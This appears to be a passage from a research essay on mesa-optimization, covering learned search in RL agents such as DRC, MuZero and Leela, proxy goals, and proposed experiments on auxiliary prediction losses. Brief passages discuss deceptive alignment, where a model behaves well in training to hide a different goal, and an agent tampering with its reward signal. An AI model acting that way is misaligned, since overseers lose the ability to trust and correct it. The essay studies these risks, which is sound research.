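In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that the compression argument fails for current training methods. He defines search as a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. Such a process has a short description but takes a lot of computation to run. Human programmers often choose it because they want a short program and have computer time to spare. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a network with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, and any of these used for search can't be used for a better policy. Vendrov therefore thinks training may well produce a diffuse collection of heuristics.

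Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this. They expect a penalty on computing time to favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance. *Searching for Search* (2022) adds that a transformer can't run the same layer twice in a single pass. If a search has to evaluate positions repeatedly, the network must learn a separate copy of the evaluation in each layer that uses it, so the search no longer has a short description either.

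Vendrov makes an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Sokoban's computer-generated levels arguably fall under this exception, so DRC's planning doesn't refute his argument. But DRC's computing budget wasn't entirely fixed, since the agent learned to walk in circles to gain time. Language-model agents can also get more computation steps by writing longer reasoning, so his argument is weaker for them.

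John Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that search needn't mean generating and scoring complete plans. Someone planning a grocery trip looks for a gap in their calendar, picks a shop near wherever they'll be, and then remembers that frozen food means going straight home afterwards, all without imagining a hundred different trips. Wentworth calls a process general-purpose search if it takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it.

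He gives two reasons why such a process can be efficient and compact:

- A searcher can produce heuristics by ignoring most of a problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide to where to look first.
- Search problems contain smaller search problems. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to San Francisco, so a single routine that accepts any goal can replace many specialized ones.

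Vendrov replied that this had substantially raised his expectation that networks would learn something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. He still rejected the compression argument and thought the point about smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks. Thane Ruthenis added in the same discussion that agents in the real world often face situations they could not have memorized a response to, which directly favours general methods.

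Wentworth also argues that good heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is useful for planning almost any road trip. If he is right, prediction losses could supply the search with heuristics as well as a transition model, because they teach the agent about its environment whatever its goal. RC-aux does this by design, with an extra head that estimates which states are within reach.

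Prediction losses might then make search arrive more abruptly as well as earlier. Wentworth thinks a system's abilities could rise rapidly when it learns general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general-purpose heuristics. An agent trained on reward alone would be less likely to build up knowledge it wasn't yet using.

### What a fixed search changes

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce the benefit of a learned search by supplying a fixed search algorithm. The network would then provide only the objective, and the more searching the fixed algorithm did, the less the network would gain from searching internally. On this view, adding prediction losses to an agent like MuZero, which has a built-in search, should be less likely to produce a mesa-optimizer than adding them to a recurrent agent without one.

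The fixed search can also have the opposite effect if the network learns to imitate it. Leela's chess network did this and learned to look ahead without the tree search. If a designer trains with a fixed search and then removes it to save computing time, the network may therefore still contain a learned search.

An agent with a fixed search can still pursue the wrong goal. MuZero's search maximizes the rewards and values that its network predicts, and these predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. MuZero wouldn't count as a mesa-optimizer, because its designers wrote the search, but it would still pursue a learned objective. Researchers would know to look for that objective in the reward and value predictions.

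### Do the Sokoban agents count?

A world model alone doesn't make a system a mesa-optimizer. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile. The missile may use a simple world model to track its target, but if it steers by a formula and never compares options, it has no goal in the sense the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires.

DRC does more than this, because it chooses between routes. Its method is also fairly general. Although DRC trained only on 10×10 boards, Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the weights that extend its paths by 1.4. They call the network a model organism of mesa-optimization, a simple example that researchers can study. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they also call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but say it has only "sort of a value function".

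The group's 2024 study was more doubtful. Besides finding no representation of each plan's value, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the thinking time a level required didn't correlate with the number of positions that A* had to explore. The answer depends partly on the definition:

| Term | What it requires | Does DRC qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (Bush and colleagues) | Forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them | Yes |
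| Search (Vendrov) | Evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best | To a small degree, since it compares few routes |
| General-purpose search (Wentworth) | Accepts any goal from a wide class | Only for different layouts of boxes and targets |
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Searches for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective | Arguably, if the strength of a path counts as a score |

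DRC is best described as a weak mesa-optimizer. It has enough of a mesa-optimizer's structure to show that training with reward and a value loss can produce a learned planner, but nobody has found a separate objective in it that they could replace.

Vendrov agrees that search is a matter of degree. If so, there may be no single moment when a mesa-optimizer appears, and it makes more sense to ask how much of an agent's reward depends on comparing options and how fast that share is growing. Mesa-optimizers would also be easier for training to reach, since each small increase in search could earn a little more reward. The danger probably increases by degrees too, because an agent that compares two routes is much less likely to find an extreme plan than one that explores thousands. Wentworth's argument about rapid gains is a reason not to assume the increase will be slow.

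### How the loss may affect the planner's goal

An agent can learn to plan well and still pursue the wrong goal. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that a mesa-optimizer's objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. For example, evolution gave humans a taste for sweet food when nutrients were scarce, and that taste now makes many people overweight.

DRC is a mild example. It loses reward with every step, but the values in its path channels don't reflect the length of a plan. It usually takes short routes on ordinary levels anyway, so there was little training pressure to correct this.

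The choice of auxiliary loss might affect which goals a planner can have. No experiment described so far tests this, so the following comparison is an inference from how the losses work. Suppose a lamp hangs over the exit in every training level, and the agent earns reward for reaching the exit.

A value-equivalent model only has to predict how much reward is coming. It can merge the lamp and the exit into one feature, since they always imply the same value. If a new level has the lamp in one room and the exit in another, the planner's destination depends on which of them the merged feature responds to. The planner can't choose the exit over the lamp if its model doesn't distinguish them. It also can't easily pursue a goal that depends on something the model omits, such as wall colour.

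A reward-free model, such as one trained to predict images, has to represent the lamp and the exit separately, so it would correctly predict which route leads to each. But a separate scorer, trained on reward, would still have to value the intended goal, and the training rewards would not determine which one that was. A planner using this model could therefore be very competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

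Neither kind of model therefore guarantees the right goal. A value-equivalent model ties the planner more closely to the training reward and limits what else it can pursue. A reward-free model allows many more goals, but it may also make the goal easier to change, because designers can retrain the scorer and keep the model. Sommer and Schilling separate the scorer from the model in this way, and planners can use their type of model to reach whatever goal image they receive.

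The evidence that reward-free models transfer to new goals is mixed. On Meta-World, adding image reconstruction or self-prediction to MuZero didn't clearly help it with new reward functions. Most real agents also train the same representation on both prediction and reward, so their models aren't purely reward-free.

### Would an early planner settle on a proxy?

A planner that forms while its world model is still poor may not be able to represent the real goal. Ruthenis develops this idea in *Convergence Towards World-Models*, which describes the environment as a network of causes. The agent's actions affect nearby variables directly, but the variable that determines its reward may be many links away. The agent first models what it can see and do, then extends the model outwards, and its heuristics develop along with the model.

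Suppose the model covers a variable that usually rises and falls with the reward, but doesn't yet cover the one that determines it. A heuristic for controlling the correlated variable earns a lot of reward, so it gains influence. When the model later covers the true cause, a better heuristic can add little reward, so it can't displace the old one and the agent keeps pursuing a proxy.

In Ruthenis's account, planning starts inside these heuristics. A heuristic may contain a routine that searches the world model for actions that lead to a particular condition, such as winning a chess game, and this condition is its goal. Several heuristics may come to share one search routine, and the agent would then pursue a mixture of their goals. The agent might also combine the goals into one explicit objective, or a single heuristic might take over, which Ruthenis considers relatively unlikely. If better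 heuristics could always replace older ones, the proxies would disappear, but Ruthenis thinks the agent would then probably tamper with the reward signal itself.

Experiments with fixed searches support part of this account. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) tested a planner that used a frozen world model to reach distant goals. On every task, two rounds of search towards an intermediate target worked better than 30 rounds towards the final goal, so a limited planner can do better by aiming at something nearby. Aiming at nearby targets did no harm here because the planner received new ones as it went along. A learned planner that started with nearby targets and kept them as ends in themselves would have a proxy goal.

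The proxy may not last. Ruthenis assumes that established heuristics are hard to replace, but gradient descent keeps changing a network as long as the changes increase reward. A proxy is most likely to last if it doesn't reduce reward in training. DRC's failure to account for plan length fits this pattern, since it persisted through two billion steps of training. An agent that trained on many levels where its proxy failed would be more likely to lose it.

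If a prediction loss builds the world model before the agent has developed strong heuristics, the model might include the true cause of the reward before a proxy has gained much influence. On Ruthenis's account, an early prediction loss could make the planner develop sooner and with a better goal. A loss added late would make the planner more capable of pursuing an existing proxy.

Better knowledge of the world doesn't always make a model safer. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton discusses a model that behaves well during training to protect a goal that differs from the training objective. Such a model would need long-term goals, an understanding of the training objective, and awareness that it is in training. Wheaton argues that the order in which these properties develop strongly affects how likely this outcome is. Prediction losses could help a model understand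 the training objective before it has goals of its own, when that understanding might shape its goals. They could also help a model that already has a different goal work out how to hide it.

### Experiments that could measure the shift

To find out whether a loss brings planning forward, researchers could train two sets of otherwise identical recurrent agents, one with a loss for predicting the next state and one without. The checkpoint tests by Bush and colleagues provide a template. Each saved agent would need at least three measurements:

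1. How well its internal model predicts the results of actions it didn't take. The decoder for this test should have different targets from the auxiliary loss, to avoid the circularity in the one-step study.
2. How much of its score depends on planning. Researchers could disable the weights that extend plans, or replace the represented plan with one from another level, and see how far the score falls.
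3. How much it gains from extra thinking time.

Researchers should compare agents with equal scores as well as equal amounts of training. A prediction loss usually speeds up learning in general, so an agent that plans earlier may just be further ahead in everything. They should also include agents trained to predict mismatched states, like the controls that weakened the case for world-model training in language-model agents. The possible results would have quite different explanations:

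| Result for the agents with the loss | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| At equal scores, they depend more on planning | The loss made a planner easier to reach |
| They learn faster, but at equal scores they depend on planning no more than the others | The loss only sped up learning |
| At equal scores, they depend less on planning | The loss mainly strengthened the reactive policy |
| Mismatched targets have the same effect | The cause was the extra training, not what the agents predicted |

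DRC on ordinary Sokoban is a poor choice for this experiment because it learns to plan quickly without the loss. The flat LSTM leaves more room for improvement. Rewarding only complete solutions would also make planning harder to learn. Researchers could vary the length of the shortest solution and the size of the network to look for settings in which only agents trained with the loss learn to plan. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, so both groups might fail to learn to plan in some of these experiments.

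If a probe found no plan, the result would be hard to interpret. *Searching for Search* warns that a probe tests only for plans in the format its designers expected, so a network might plan in a form that the probe can't detect. Measuring thinking time doesn't depend on the format, which is one reason to use both methods.

Switching off the auxiliary prediction loss partway through training would test whether the agent needs it only to start planning or also to maintain its world model. In the first case, the agent would keep planning and continue to improve. In the second, the planner would decay because reward alone wasn't enough to maintain the model.

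Researchers could use the same agents to test whether the prediction loss affects the goal they learn. In training, boxes might always belong on targets that are both red and next to a wall. At each checkpoint, researchers would test the agents on levels where each target has only one of these features. If an early preference for one kind of target persisted as the world model improved, that would support Ruthenis's account of entrenched proxies. To test whether building the world model first prevents this entrenchment, researchers could add the prediction loss from the start in some runs and only after the preference had formed in others.
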